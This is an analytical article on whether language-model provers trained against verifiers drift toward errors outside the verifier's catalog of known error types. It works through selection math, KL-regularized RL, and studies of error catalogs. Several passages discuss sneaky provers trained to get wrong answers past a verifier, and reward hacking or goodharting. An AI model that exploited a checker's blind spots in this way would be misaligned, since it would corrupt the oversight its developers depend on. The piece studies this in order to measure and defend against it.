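# Do provers trained against a verifier make errors outside its catalog of known errors?

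## Provers, verifiers and lists of known errors

In work on large language models, a prover is a model that writes a solution to be checked, and a verifier is the model, computer program or person that checks it. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a statement is true. The weaker party does not have to be able to solve the problem, as long as it can tell good solutions from bad ones. Developers use verifiers to choose among a model's answers and to train the model that writes them. Training against a verifier can make the prover produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

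Many verifiers learn from examples, some of which are based on a list of known error types. To build these examples, researchers study how models go wrong, name the types of error they find, such as arithmetic slips or misread questions, and create training data for each type. Such a list, or error catalog, is finite, and nobody has drawn up a complete list of the mistakes a prover might make. This raises the question of whether the errors that remain after a prover trains against such a verifier are uncatalogued, meaning that they fit no type on the verifier's list.

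### What a verifier learns from

Outcome labels mark a whole solution right or wrong by its final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used such labels to train a verifier on grade-school math problems. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution by checking its final answer against the known one. From these, the verifier learned to predict the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and these were labeled correct too.

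In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model, a learned verifier that scores each step, multiplied the step probabilities together to score a whole solution, so one doubtful step lowered the total. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a model can be biased or miscalibrated because it is a learned approximation to correctness.

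Neither sort of label shows what type of error a step contains, such as a slip or a misreading. To get data labeled by error type, researchers usually start from a correct solution and insert errors into it. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, used six types, including calculation errors, contradictions between steps and fabricated facts. For each step of a correct solution, they had a language model judge whether an error of a given type could go there, then used a separate prompt to have a model write the incorrect step. They trained six verifiers, one for each type.

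Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a stricter method on chains of formal logic. Their program corrupts one intermediate step, recomputes everything after it, and for most error types confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. The training set has 20,000 examples of eleven error types, and more than half of them are confusions about "or", such as reading "one or the other" as "both or neither". Chi and Wang concede that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

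Only verifiers built in this last way have a catalog in the strict sense. A verifier trained on outcome or step labels learns from whatever errors the prover happened to make during data collection. Researchers can sort those errors into types afterwards, but the list played no part in training, so "outside the list" describes the sorting more than the verifier. This limits what can be concluded from experiments such as the one in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose verifier learned from comparisons between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. A rubric, a written list of criteria for a judge model to apply, is an intermediate case because it adds a catalog to the judge's instructions without changing the training data.

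A verifier can learn to locate errors in a solution without a catalog of known errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason about a solution, label every step and then give an overall verdict. They rewarded it only for the verdict, but it also got better at labelling steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, it reached an F1 score of 85.2 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for a prompted GPT-5.4. However, such a verifier has no list that could be used to check whether an error is new to it.

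### One problem and several wrong answers

This example is adapted from a problem in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? Suppose the verifier's catalog has only two types of error, arithmetic slips and misreadings of the question.

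| Solution | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is 5 × 9 = 45. | 45 | Correct |
| Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is 5 × 9 = 40. | 40 | Arithmetic slip |
| The father is five times as old as Aliya, so he is 5 × 3 = 15. | 15 | Misreading |
| Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is 5 × 9 = 45. | 54 | Neither type |

In the last row, the solver's reasoning and arithmetic are correct, but it miscopies the result. This error is uncatalogued if the list has only two types of error.

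An error is an honest mistake if the model that made it was neither trained nor instructed to get past a verifier. An optimized error is one that arises or survives because someone selected or trained the prover for the verifier's approval. The difference is in where the error came from, which the text of a solution may not show. One of OpenAI's examples, from a model trained to mislead, multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which looks like an ordinary slip.

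### How a verifier puts pressure on a prover

The mildest form of pressure is best-of-N selection, which leaves the prover unchanged. The prover writes many solutions, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. This usually helps because correct solutions tend to score well, but it also favors wrong solutions that the verifier scores too highly. When Cobbe and colleagues had one of their verifiers choose among more and more samples, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. That explanation is an inference from the curve and doesn't identify the kinds of error those solutions contained.

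Reinforcement learning changes the prover itself. The prover writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the prover so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. Any wrong answer that the verifier accepts is then, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes it, a shortcut to reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, set out the bookkeeping for a verifier that accepts every correct solution and some incorrect ones. Training maximizes the probability of acceptance, J, which is a sum:

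J = P(correct) + P(wrong but accepted)

J depends only on the total share of solutions the verifier accepts, not on how many of those are correct. Say a prover starts with 60 percent correct solutions, 10 percent accepted errors and 30 percent rejected errors, for a reward of 0.70. If it ends with 55 percent correct solutions and 35 percent accepted errors, its reward has risen to 0.90 even though fewer of its solutions are correct. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, however complete, because the record is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Finding where a prover's errors lie requires a separate way to check which answers are correct.

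A catalog of known errors can be used directly to set such a reward. In *LM²*, Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) trained a verifier on 3,674 examples, with labels for four kinds of mistake (conceptual, computational, procedural and misunderstood question), for the mistake's position in the answer and for "no mistake". They then used the verifier's output to reward a model that writes sub-questions for a separate, fixed solver. The rewards included minus 0.2 for a misunderstood question, minus 0.05 for a computational mistake and plus 1 for no mistake. The verifier has no label for other kinds of mistake, but it can still flag one by its position, which carries a separate penalty of between minus 0.08 and minus 0.2, or give it a label that does not fit. If it labels the error "no mistake", the model receives the full point. The study does not test which of these outcomes is most common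 during training, and its main measure was accuracy on exam questions.

It matters a good deal what a prover is rewarded for. A sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to play both this role and a helpful one, in which the solution has to be correct and convincing. Rewarding wrong solutions requires knowing the right answer, and a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), gives that answer to the sneaky model so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid the right solution. An ordinary prover is rewarded only with the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward too and called it "goodharting", after the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

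An ordinary prover can get a verifier's approval by solving the problem correctly, and it may do so whenever it can. Its errors come from problems where it couldn't find a correct solution, or could more easily find a wrong one that the verifier would accept. A sneaky prover makes errors on problems it could have solved, so its output is good evidence about which errors can get past a verifier, but much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary prover would make them.

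### Where the errors could go

With the same two-type catalog, suppose a prover makes 100 errors on a set of problems before training: 60 slips, 30 misreadings and 10 errors of other kinds. Researchers then train it to produce solutions that the verifier accepts, and sort the errors that remain.

Training a prover against a verifier may raise the share of its errors that fall outside the verifier's catalog of known errors. This rise, called a shift off the catalog, can happen even if the prover learns no new kinds of error. For example, a prover might make 100 errors, 90 of them in the catalog. If training removes 75 of the catalogued errors and leaves the 10 uncatalogued ones, those 10 become 40 percent of the remaining 25. Counting uncatalogued errors per thousand problems before and after training would distinguish this case from one in which the prover makes more of them than before.

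Alternatively, the prover may still make errors of the types in the catalog, but in subtler forms that the verifier tends to miss. The misreading in the table gives Shawna a father six years older than she is, and a verifier could reject that simply because it is implausible. A prover that reads "three times as old" as "three times older" gets 3 + 9 = 12 for Shawna and 60 for her father. This is also a misreading, but the ages it produces are plausible.

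Or the mix may not change, because training cuts every type by about the same proportion or hardly touches any of them.

Counting errors by type will not always distinguish these outcomes. The split can be 60, 30 and 10 percent both when errors have become subtler and when the mix is simply unchanged. The acceptance rate, which is the fraction of wrong solutions of a given type that the verifier passes, distinguishes the two. If the same verifier passed 5 percent of the prover's misreadings before training and passes half of them afterwards, the misreadings have become subtler, even if they still make up the same share of errors.

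Whether an error counts as outside the catalog depends on how finely the catalog divides errors. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) sorts a model's errors on 583 mathematics problems into five broad categories and 21 narrow ones. The broad category of logical and reasoning errors contains 230 cases, and it includes both applying a theorem whose conditions do not hold and picking the wrong answer from a set of correctly derived candidates. A prover that shifted from the first of these errors to the second would be outside a verifier's catalog that listed only the first, but still inside one that listed "logical error".

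Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* that error lists fixed in advance are too broad and too static. They had a model describe what was wrong in 304,865 incorrect solutions, then used a clustering algorithm to group the descriptions into 39 types. But they chose that number using statistical criteria, and a different criterion could produce different groups.

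How the miscopied 54 is classified depends on the list of errors used. Yoshida and colleagues would call it a transcription mistake and put it under "Others". It is a format error, one of seven named types, by the definitions in *AMIR-GRPO* (2026). On the list of Li and colleagues, it would probably count as a logical inconsistency, since the final answer contradicts the line before it.

Many catalogs, including the one in *AMIR-GRPO*, end with an "Other" type for whatever the rest do not cover. If a prover shifted to errors outside such a catalog, the change would appear, if at all, as a rise in the "Other" count, which would not show what the new errors are. That count can also be a poor guide to how many errors there are. Of the 52 cases that Yoshida and colleagues file under "Others", 37 are transcription mistakes, and in the other 15 the answer key was wrong or the model was right after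 all.

Splitting "Other" into several catch-all categories can completely hide a shift in errors. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on 28 types of error in translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. To give every error a place, they classify any that matches no specific type by whether it occurs in the premises, the conclusion or a supporting definition. They acknowledge that rare or newly emerging errors may not fit the 28 types cleanly. But under their rules no error can fall outside the list, so a new kind of mistake would appear in the tables only as, say, a few more conclusion errors.

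## The argument that selection moves errors off the list, and where it fails

Software testers described a similar shift away from known errors decades ago. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called it the pesticide paradox: every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" which that method cannot catch. Beizer argued that test suites wear out because programmers learn from the results and change their habits to avoid the bugs they know about. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an entry-level exam for software testers, still includes the principle as "Tests wear out". The "subtler" bugs could be new kinds, which would fall outside an error catalog, or better-hidden examples of kinds already in it.

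Economists have a related result about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying for the measured tasks draws attention away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied similar reasoning to an AI system whose reward covers only some of the things its user cares about, and gave conditions under which optimizing that reward indefinitely makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad.

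In the economic model, unmeasured work gets worse because the worker neglects it. The argument about error catalogs does not require this neglect, because a verifier that removes some types of error more thoroughly than others will change the mix of remaining errors even if the prover is as careful as before.

### One pass through the verifier

Suppose that errors of type k have share p_k among a prover's honest mistakes, and that the verifier accepts a fraction a_k of them. Then a fraction p_k × a_k of all the honest mistakes are of type k and also get past the verifier. Dividing by the same product summed over all types gives the type's share among accepted errors:

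share of type k = (p_k × a_k) / (p_1 × a_1 + p_2 × a_2 + ...)

The denominator is the verifier's average acceptance rate for errors. A type of error gains share if the verifier accepts it more often than average, and loses share if less often.

The following numbers are invented. The catalog lists calculation errors and misreadings, and the verifier accepts few of either.

| Type of error | Share of honest mistakes | Acceptance rate | Product | Share of accepted errors |
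|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Misreading | 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Uncatalogued | 10% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 40% |

The products add up to 0.10, so the verifier accepts one error in ten. It accepts uncatalogued errors at four times that rate, so their share rises from 10 percent of all errors to 40 percent of accepted errors.

Their number still falls: of the 10 uncatalogued errors in every 100 honest mistakes, only 4 get past the verifier.

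### Repeated filtering and reinforcement learning

A developer could now retrain the prover on the accepted solutions, so that it makes errors in the new proportions, and filter its output again. If the acceptance rates stay the same, each round multiplies every error type's share by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to total 100 percent. After n rounds, type k's share is proportional to p_k × a_k^n. The shares of calculation, misreading and uncatalogued errors go from 60/30/10 to 30/30/40 after one round, about 7/15/78 after two and about 1/4/94 after three.

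Reinforcement learning can lead to the same mix without any explicit filtering. In a common form of it, the developer maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write π₀ for the original prover's distribution over solutions, π for the new one and r(x) for the reward of solution x. The objective is

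E_π[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the distribution that maximizes it is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the second formula for r(x) and put the result into the objective, which then becomes β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so that is the best choice.

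Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists call the same form the Boltzmann distribution, and that control theorists knew it years before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

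The filtering result follows if the reward r(x) is log a(x), where a(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts solution x. Then exp(r(x)/β) equals a(x) to the power 1/β, so 1/β is the equivalent number of filtering rounds. A β of 1 corresponds to one round and a β of 1/2 to two. A stronger penalty, with β at 2, corresponds to half a round and gives a mix of about 46/32/22.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar equivalence for models that learn from their own selected outputs. In its setup, someone picks one of K candidates, with higher-reward candidates more likely to be picked, and the next model learns from the selected outputs. As K grows, t rounds become equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Selection is weaker for small K, because no output can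 become more than K times as likely in one round. Picking the better of two solutions therefore could not raise the uncatalogued share from 10 to 40 percent in one round.

Developers don't usually use log a as the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the optimum has the same form for any reward, whether it comes from human preferences or from a verifier. The speed of the shift does depend on the reward. If the reward is the acceptance probability and β is 0.1, the split in the example is about 14/11/75. Weakening the penalty further moves the errors toward whatever the verifier accepts most often.

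### A well-hidden error of a listed type

So far, every calculation error has had the same 5 percent chance of getting past the verifier, but real errors of the same type vary a good deal in how easy they are to catch. A verifier should easily catch 5 × 9 = 40, but it might well miss 47 × 86 = 4,052 (the correct answer is 4,042) unless it redoes the multiplication.

Suppose the rest of the example stays the same, but 3 of the 60 percentage points of calculation errors are subtle ones that the verifier accepts 90 percent of the time. It accepts about 0.5 percent of the errors in the other 57 points, so its average acceptance rate for calculation errors is still 5 percent.

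| Rounds of filtering | All calculation errors alike | Some calculation errors subtle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60/30/10 | 60/30/10 |
| One | 30/30/40 | 30/30/40 |
| Two | 7/15/78 | 56/7/37 |
| Three | 1/4/94 | 77/1/22 |

The first round gives the same result in both cases, because it depends only on each type's average acceptance rate. But after that round, 27 of the 30 points of calculation errors are subtle ones, and the verifier accepts most of those in the next round too, so its acceptance rate for calculation errors as a whole rises from 5 percent to 81 percent. The uncatalogued share rises at first and then falls, and most of the remaining errors are eventually of a type on the list.

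An error type's share in later rounds depends on how much acceptance varies within the type, as well as on average acceptance. After two rounds, the share is proportional to p_k times the average of a², which equals the square of a's average plus its variance. For calculation errors, the average of a² is 0.0025 when all of them are alike and 0.0405, about sixteen times as much, when some are subtle.

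Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained in this way converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided that it could produce such outputs to begin with. For a prover, this means that the remaining errors are the individual ones the verifier is most likely to accept, among those the prover can produce. These need not belong to the type of error that the verifier accepts most often on average. In a related finding, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome of arithmetic training.

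The same reasoning can also bring back the shift toward uncatalogued errors. These errors are a mixed group, so the verifier's acceptance rate may vary even more among them than among calculation errors. Suppose it accepts 4 of their 10 points 95 percent of the time and the other 6 about 3 percent of the time, which keeps their average at 0.40. With the subtle calculation errors still in the pool, the mix after two rounds is about 38/5/57, and in the limit all the errors are uncatalogued. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two groups contains the error the verifier accepts most often, which can't be determined from average acceptance rates by type.

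A researcher who tests the argument by filtering a prover's solutions once and sorting the surviving errors would find 30/30/40 in either case. To tell the cases apart, the researcher would need acceptance rates for individual errors, or would have to train the prover for longer and see whether listed types become harder to catch.

### What has to be true for errors to leave the list

The original argument therefore has three premises: the verifier accepts unlisted errors more often than listed ones, the prover can produce unlisted errors, and no listed type of error has a variant that the verifier accepts even more often.

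Multiplying shares by acceptance rates cannot create an error that the prover never makes. In practice, selection can also miss very rare errors. Suppose one honest mistake in 100,000 is of an unlisted type that the verifier accepts 40 percent of the time, while it accepts all others 10 percent of the time. On paper, the odds of the rare type quadruple with each round, and after nine rounds it accounts for most errors. But a sample of 10,000 errors has only about a one in ten chance of containing even one of that type, and training cannot reinforce an error that never appears in the sample. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise concludes that a verifier's errors do most harm when the prover can find and reproduce them. However, the formula leaves out generalization from related errors, which may lead a prover to start making errors it almost never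 made before.

The argument also holds only if different types of error can occur on the same problem. The formula for the optimum applies to each problem separately, so training shifts probability among the solutions to one problem, not between problems. If the prover can't solve any of the problems and each problem provokes only one type of error, the overall mix stays at 60/30/10 however strong the training is. If the prover sometimes finds a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it, training can also shift probability from the errors to that solution.

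Many verifiers also give the same verdict every time they check the same solution. An acceptance rate of 5 percent then means that the verifier accepts one calculation error in twenty and will accept that same one every time. If retraining only makes the accepted solutions more likely, a second round removes no errors and the mix stays at 30/30/40. The shares keep moving only if the prover generalizes from accepted solutions to new ones. A prover that learns only which broad types of error are accepted will write new calculation errors, most of which the verifier rejects, and follow the path to 7/15/78. If it learns to make the particular kind of slip the verifier misses, it will follow the path to 56/7/37. How finely a prover distinguishes among its own errors may therefore matter as much as how the verifier treats them.

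Actual training adds a bias toward errors that are already common. A yes/no verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward, so at the KL-regularized optimum the accepted answers to a problem keep their original proportions. But training moves toward that optimum in many small steps and may not reach it, and accepted answers that appear more often influence those steps more. Moya and colleagues analyzed accepted errors competing with correct answers and found that, other things equal, the larger the errors' share of accepted answers, the stronger the pressure for that share to grow. In one set of their simulations, correctness improved when errors began as 10 percent of accepted answers, improved and then declined when they began as 30 percent, and fell throughout when they began as 50 percent.

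The study did not compare types of error with one another. If the same pressure applies to them, it would favor the types that the prover already makes often and that get past the verifier. Those types may well be on the list, because researchers who build a catalog from observed mistakes are more likely to notice the common ones. In the example, though, accepted errors of the three types are initially almost equally common, at 3, 3 and 4 in every 100 honest mistakes, so neither listed type would start with an advantage.

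The drift to a single most accepted error also assumes that the verifier never changes. A developer who finds the subtle multiplication slips can add them to the training data, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating an incomplete reward over time can give better outcomes than optimizing a fixed one. Rotating among several verifiers that miss different errors might also help. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies retraining under several differing preferences, and finds that the model doesn't have to collapse onto one kind of output. Mixing some original data into every round has a similar effect, since Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model then stays within a bounded distance of where it started.

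Finally, the verifier's skill may carry over to errors that are not on its list. A verifier trained on examples of calculation errors and misreadings might have learned to recognize those two patterns, or it might have learned to check whether each step follows from the one before. In the latter case, it could catch a miscopied number or a misused theorem as often as a calculation error. If it accepts every type of error at the same rate, that rate cancels out of the share formula and the mix stays at 60/30/10. This is true even of a very good verifier that accepts only 1 percent of the errors of each type. For the mix to stay the same over many rounds, the verifier must also accept all errors within a type at the same rate, since otherwise the errors that are hardest to detect would still make up a growing share.

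Partial carryover slows the shift. Suppose the verifier accepts 12 percent of uncatalogued errors instead of 40 percent, with the rates for the listed types still at 5 and 10 percent and no variation within a type. One round then raises the uncatalogued share from 10 percent to only 17 percent. Uncatalogued errors eventually predominate, but they don't overtake misreadings until the seventh round, which corresponds to a β of about 0.14. A developer who stops earlier or uses a stronger penalty would find mostly listed errors.

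Some unlisted errors are also easier to catch than listed ones. If a catalog lists only calculation errors and misreadings, a solution that breaks off halfway is an unlisted error, yet almost any verifier would reject it. If most unlisted errors were like that, training against the verifier would reduce their share of all errors.

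## What catalogs of honest mistakes cover, and what verifiers built on them miss

Researchers can measure two quantities in this argument: the share of honest mistakes that already fall outside a catalog, and the rates at which a verifier accepts listed and unlisted errors. In the invented example, a tenth of the mistakes were outside the catalog. Real catalogs omit from one in two thousand errors to more than half, depending largely on how researchers build them and what they count.

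### How researchers draw up a catalog

The oldest method treats a wrong answer as the result of the right procedure with something changed. Researchers studying children's arithmetic in the 1970s called these changes "bugs". For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 52 − 37 = 25, and will make the same mistake on many other problems. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, apply this idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model change up to eight lines in a program for the correct rule. They kept the changed program if its output differed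 from the wrong answer by at most two cells. A model then assigned each of these programs to one of seven error types the researchers had defined by hand, such as applying the right operation to only some of the objects, or marked it "unclassifiable".

Another approach derives the types of error from the structure of the task. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, study models that look for memory flaws in C and C++ code, such as a program using memory after freeing it. They make the model fill in a form with the relevant variables and operations, each change of state along each path through the code, a judgment on each kind of flaw, and a verdict. Their eight types of error follow from this form. For example, a model can list the wrong variables, record a change of state that the code does not make, or give a verdict that contradicts its own entries.

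Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, looked at the mistakes small models made in four-digit multiplication. They then wrote six kinds of random change to imitate them, such as adding or dropping a carry.

Catalogs can also come from models' critiques of other models. For *GRACE* (2026), Pham, Le and Luu collected step-by-step answers from ten models to questions about supplied passages. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote a description of the error in each faulty step, and a clustering algorithm sorted about 30,000 descriptions into 138 groups. The researchers merged these into eight categories, four for errors of logic and four for misuse of the passage. On a first attempt, the algorithm had put the logical errors, more than 10,000, into a single cluster because the descriptions were too general. The errors separated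 only after the researchers asked for the logical structure of each mistake.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build a catalog of errors. A panel of four models first listed the defects in three other models' solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American high-school mathematics competition. A language model then read these defects in batches and added a new type only when a defect fitted none of the existing ones. The final catalog has eight categories and 56 subtypes. Wang and colleagues present it as a demonstration and did not validate it, and they warn that a second run could give different labels and counts.

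### How many honest mistakes fit

To test their eight types, Hu and colleagues took 3,000 completed forms from six models and asked three other models, which had not seen the types, to describe any errors. The three judges used 324 different labels a total of 41,365 times. All but 21 of these uses (about 99.95 percent) fitted one of the eight types. Of the 21, 11 were formatting slips such as misnumbered steps, and 10 were one-off remarks about particular functions.

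The form accounts for much of this, because a model that fills in fixed fields can go wrong only in those fields, and the catalog has an error type for each kind of entry. Hu and colleagues also require a type of error to recur, so a mistake that happens once cannot count as evidence of a missing type. The 41,365 are labels that judges gave, with up to three judges describing the same mistake, and nobody confirmed each one as a real error.

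The fit between errors and catalog is much looser on ARC. LeGris and colleagues found no suitable type for 22.3 percent of the wrong human attempts they sorted. They also tested two models that reason at length before answering. The unclassifiable share was 9.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 9.7 percent at high reasoning effort, 22.8 percent at medium and 33.4 percent at low.

All these percentages leave out the errors that no edited program could reproduce, which are about half of the total. On the puzzles used for sorting, the researchers set aside near misses and copied grids, and the search reproduced 52 percent of people's remaining wrong attempts. About 78 percent of the reproduced attempts fitted a named type, so the catalog accounts for about 41 percent of the remaining attempts. The same calculation gives about 47 percent for Qwen. The errors outside the catalog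 may not be new kinds, because the method can replace lines of a program but not add any, so it tends to miss mistakes that make the rule more complicated.

The uncatalogued share of GPT-OSS-120B's errors more than tripled with no verifier involved, because the model did less reasoning. It also failed on twice as many puzzles at low reasoning effort, but the trend looks similar on the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models made mistakes. A researcher who finds more uncatalogued errors after training would therefore have to check whether the prover had also started to reason more briefly.

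*GRACE* dropped about 14 percent of the critiques before naming its categories because they belonged to no cluster. The clustering algorithm leaves out critiques with few close neighbors, so these could describe rare kinds of error or common ones that the critic worded unusually. Judges later had to assign each faulty step to a listed category, so their labels can't show which kinds of error the list lacks.

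Wang and colleagues tested their catalog on a fourth model, Nemotron 3 Super, whose solutions they had not used to build it. Four of the 56 subtypes are "other" bins within a category. Two of these received 35 of the model's 3,384 defects, or about 1 percent, and the other two received none. This is a better test than checking the catalog against the errors it came from, although the problems were the same 30. But the procedure resubmitted any unlabeled defect until it had a label, and some of the named subtypes are very broad. The largest, with 27 percent of the defects, is "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise". It describes what the model did after its mistake, so it would also cover a new kind of false premise.

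### Different labelers, different shares

Each error type's share of a catalog depends on who labels the errors. Pham and colleagues had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, criticize the steps Qwen had criticized, and matched each new critique to the nearest of the original clusters. They also repeated the procedure from scratch with Gemma as the critic. The results for errors of logic were as follows:

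| Category | Qwen's critiques | Gemma's critiques, original clusters | Gemma's critiques, new clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | 27.4% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Reversing a logical or causal relation | 25.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Claiming more than the premises support | 23.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| Misreading the argument | 21.7% | 25.7% | 29.1% |

Reversed reasoning fell from 25.7 to 13.3 percent, although the steps were the same. The repeat from scratch produced the same eight categories, and Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that the list is stable and only the shares vary. That seems fair, though people did the final merging both times.

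To tell where a prover's errors go, though, we need to compare shares. Changing the critic moved one share by 12 points. In the earlier example, where the verifier's skill partly carries over to unlisted errors, a round of selection raised the uncatalogued share by only seven points.

Judges can differ far more than this. On the same 3,000 forms in Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 flagged a verdict as contradicting the reasoning 152 times, Mistral Large 422 times and DeepSeek-V3 2,205 times.

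Labelers agree more often on whether a step is wrong than on what is wrong with it. The three models that labeled the *GRACE* data were unanimous on whether a step was faulty 79.2 percent of the time, and on the category of error 62.1 percent of the time. Trained people agreed reasonably well on solutions that the researchers had chosen because the models disagreed about them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.82 for whether a step was faulty and 0.75 for the category.

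A labeler can also be consistent but wrong. LeGris and colleagues created 148 test errors by changing correct programs in known ways. Their classifier gave the same label about 95 percent of the time on repeated runs, but its most common label was right for only 85.1 percent of the errors. Accuracy fell to 76.4 percent when the method was given only the wrong grid and first had to find a program that would produce it.

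Most of that further drop comes from wrong answers with more than one explanation. In one puzzle, the solver should expand single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new color. If the central cell keeps its old color, the solver may have recolored only the background cells or forgotten to fill in the middle of the square, which are different types of error. A prover's written reasoning may help show which error it made, but a comparison of errors before and after training still has to correct for labeling mistakes.

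### What coverage leaves open

Coverage is the share of errors that belong to the catalog's listed types, for a prover that has not been trained against the verifier. In the notation used earlier, it is the sum of p_k over those types. It does not take into account the acceptance rate a_k, which determines which errors gain share once selection starts.

If the 21 leftover labels in the vulnerability audit had all been real errors, and a verifier accepted 40 percent of such errors and 5 percent of all others, each round of filtering would multiply the odds that a remaining error was one of these by eight. Their share of errors would rise from 0.05 percent to 0.4 percent after one round, 21 percent after three and 68 percent after four. If the verifier accepted them at the same rate as other errors, their share would stay at 0.05 percent. The audit is compatible with either outcome because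 it counted errors but did not test which of them a verifier would accept.

Low coverage also doesn't mean that provers will shift to errors outside the catalog. The unclassifiable human errors on ARC tend to correspond to short, degenerate programs, about 46 percent shorter than the correct ones, and a verifier might well reject these easily.

In ARC, too, an error can pass a check for reasons unrelated to the catalog. One obvious check is to run a proposed rule on the puzzle's example grids. Of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, only 1.7 percent came from rules that fitted every example and still gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The figure was 1.1 percent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 7.3 percent for Qwen, the most accurate model in the study. The check would accept only these errors, so only they would survive training against it. But a rule that fits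 every example could belong to any of the seven types or to none, so we can't tell from the coverage figures whether the surviving errors would be in the catalog.

### Listed errors that get past a checker

The direct way to test whether verifiers accept unlisted errors more often than listed ones is to leave some error types out of a verifier's training and measure how often it accepts errors of those types. None of these five studies reports such rates, though there are good measurements of how often checkers accept listed errors.

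Hu and colleagues inserted errors of all eight types into forms completed by Claude Sonnet 5. Their checker uses ordinary programs for most types and a language model for the rest, mainly unsupported assumptions and missed aliases (two names for the same piece of memory). They compared it with language models that did all the checking, with separate instructions for each type of error. The table gives the share of inserted errors that each checker accepted in code that uses memory after freeing it.

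| Type of inserted error | Programs plus GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 alone | Mistral Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 47% | 38% | 2% |
| Unsupported assumption | 67% | 66% | 4% |
| Wrong state change | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Missed alias | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| Missing step | 41% | 84% | 0% |
| Path that does not exist | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Reliance on code that never runs | 9% | 65% | 0% |
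| Verdict contradicts the reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

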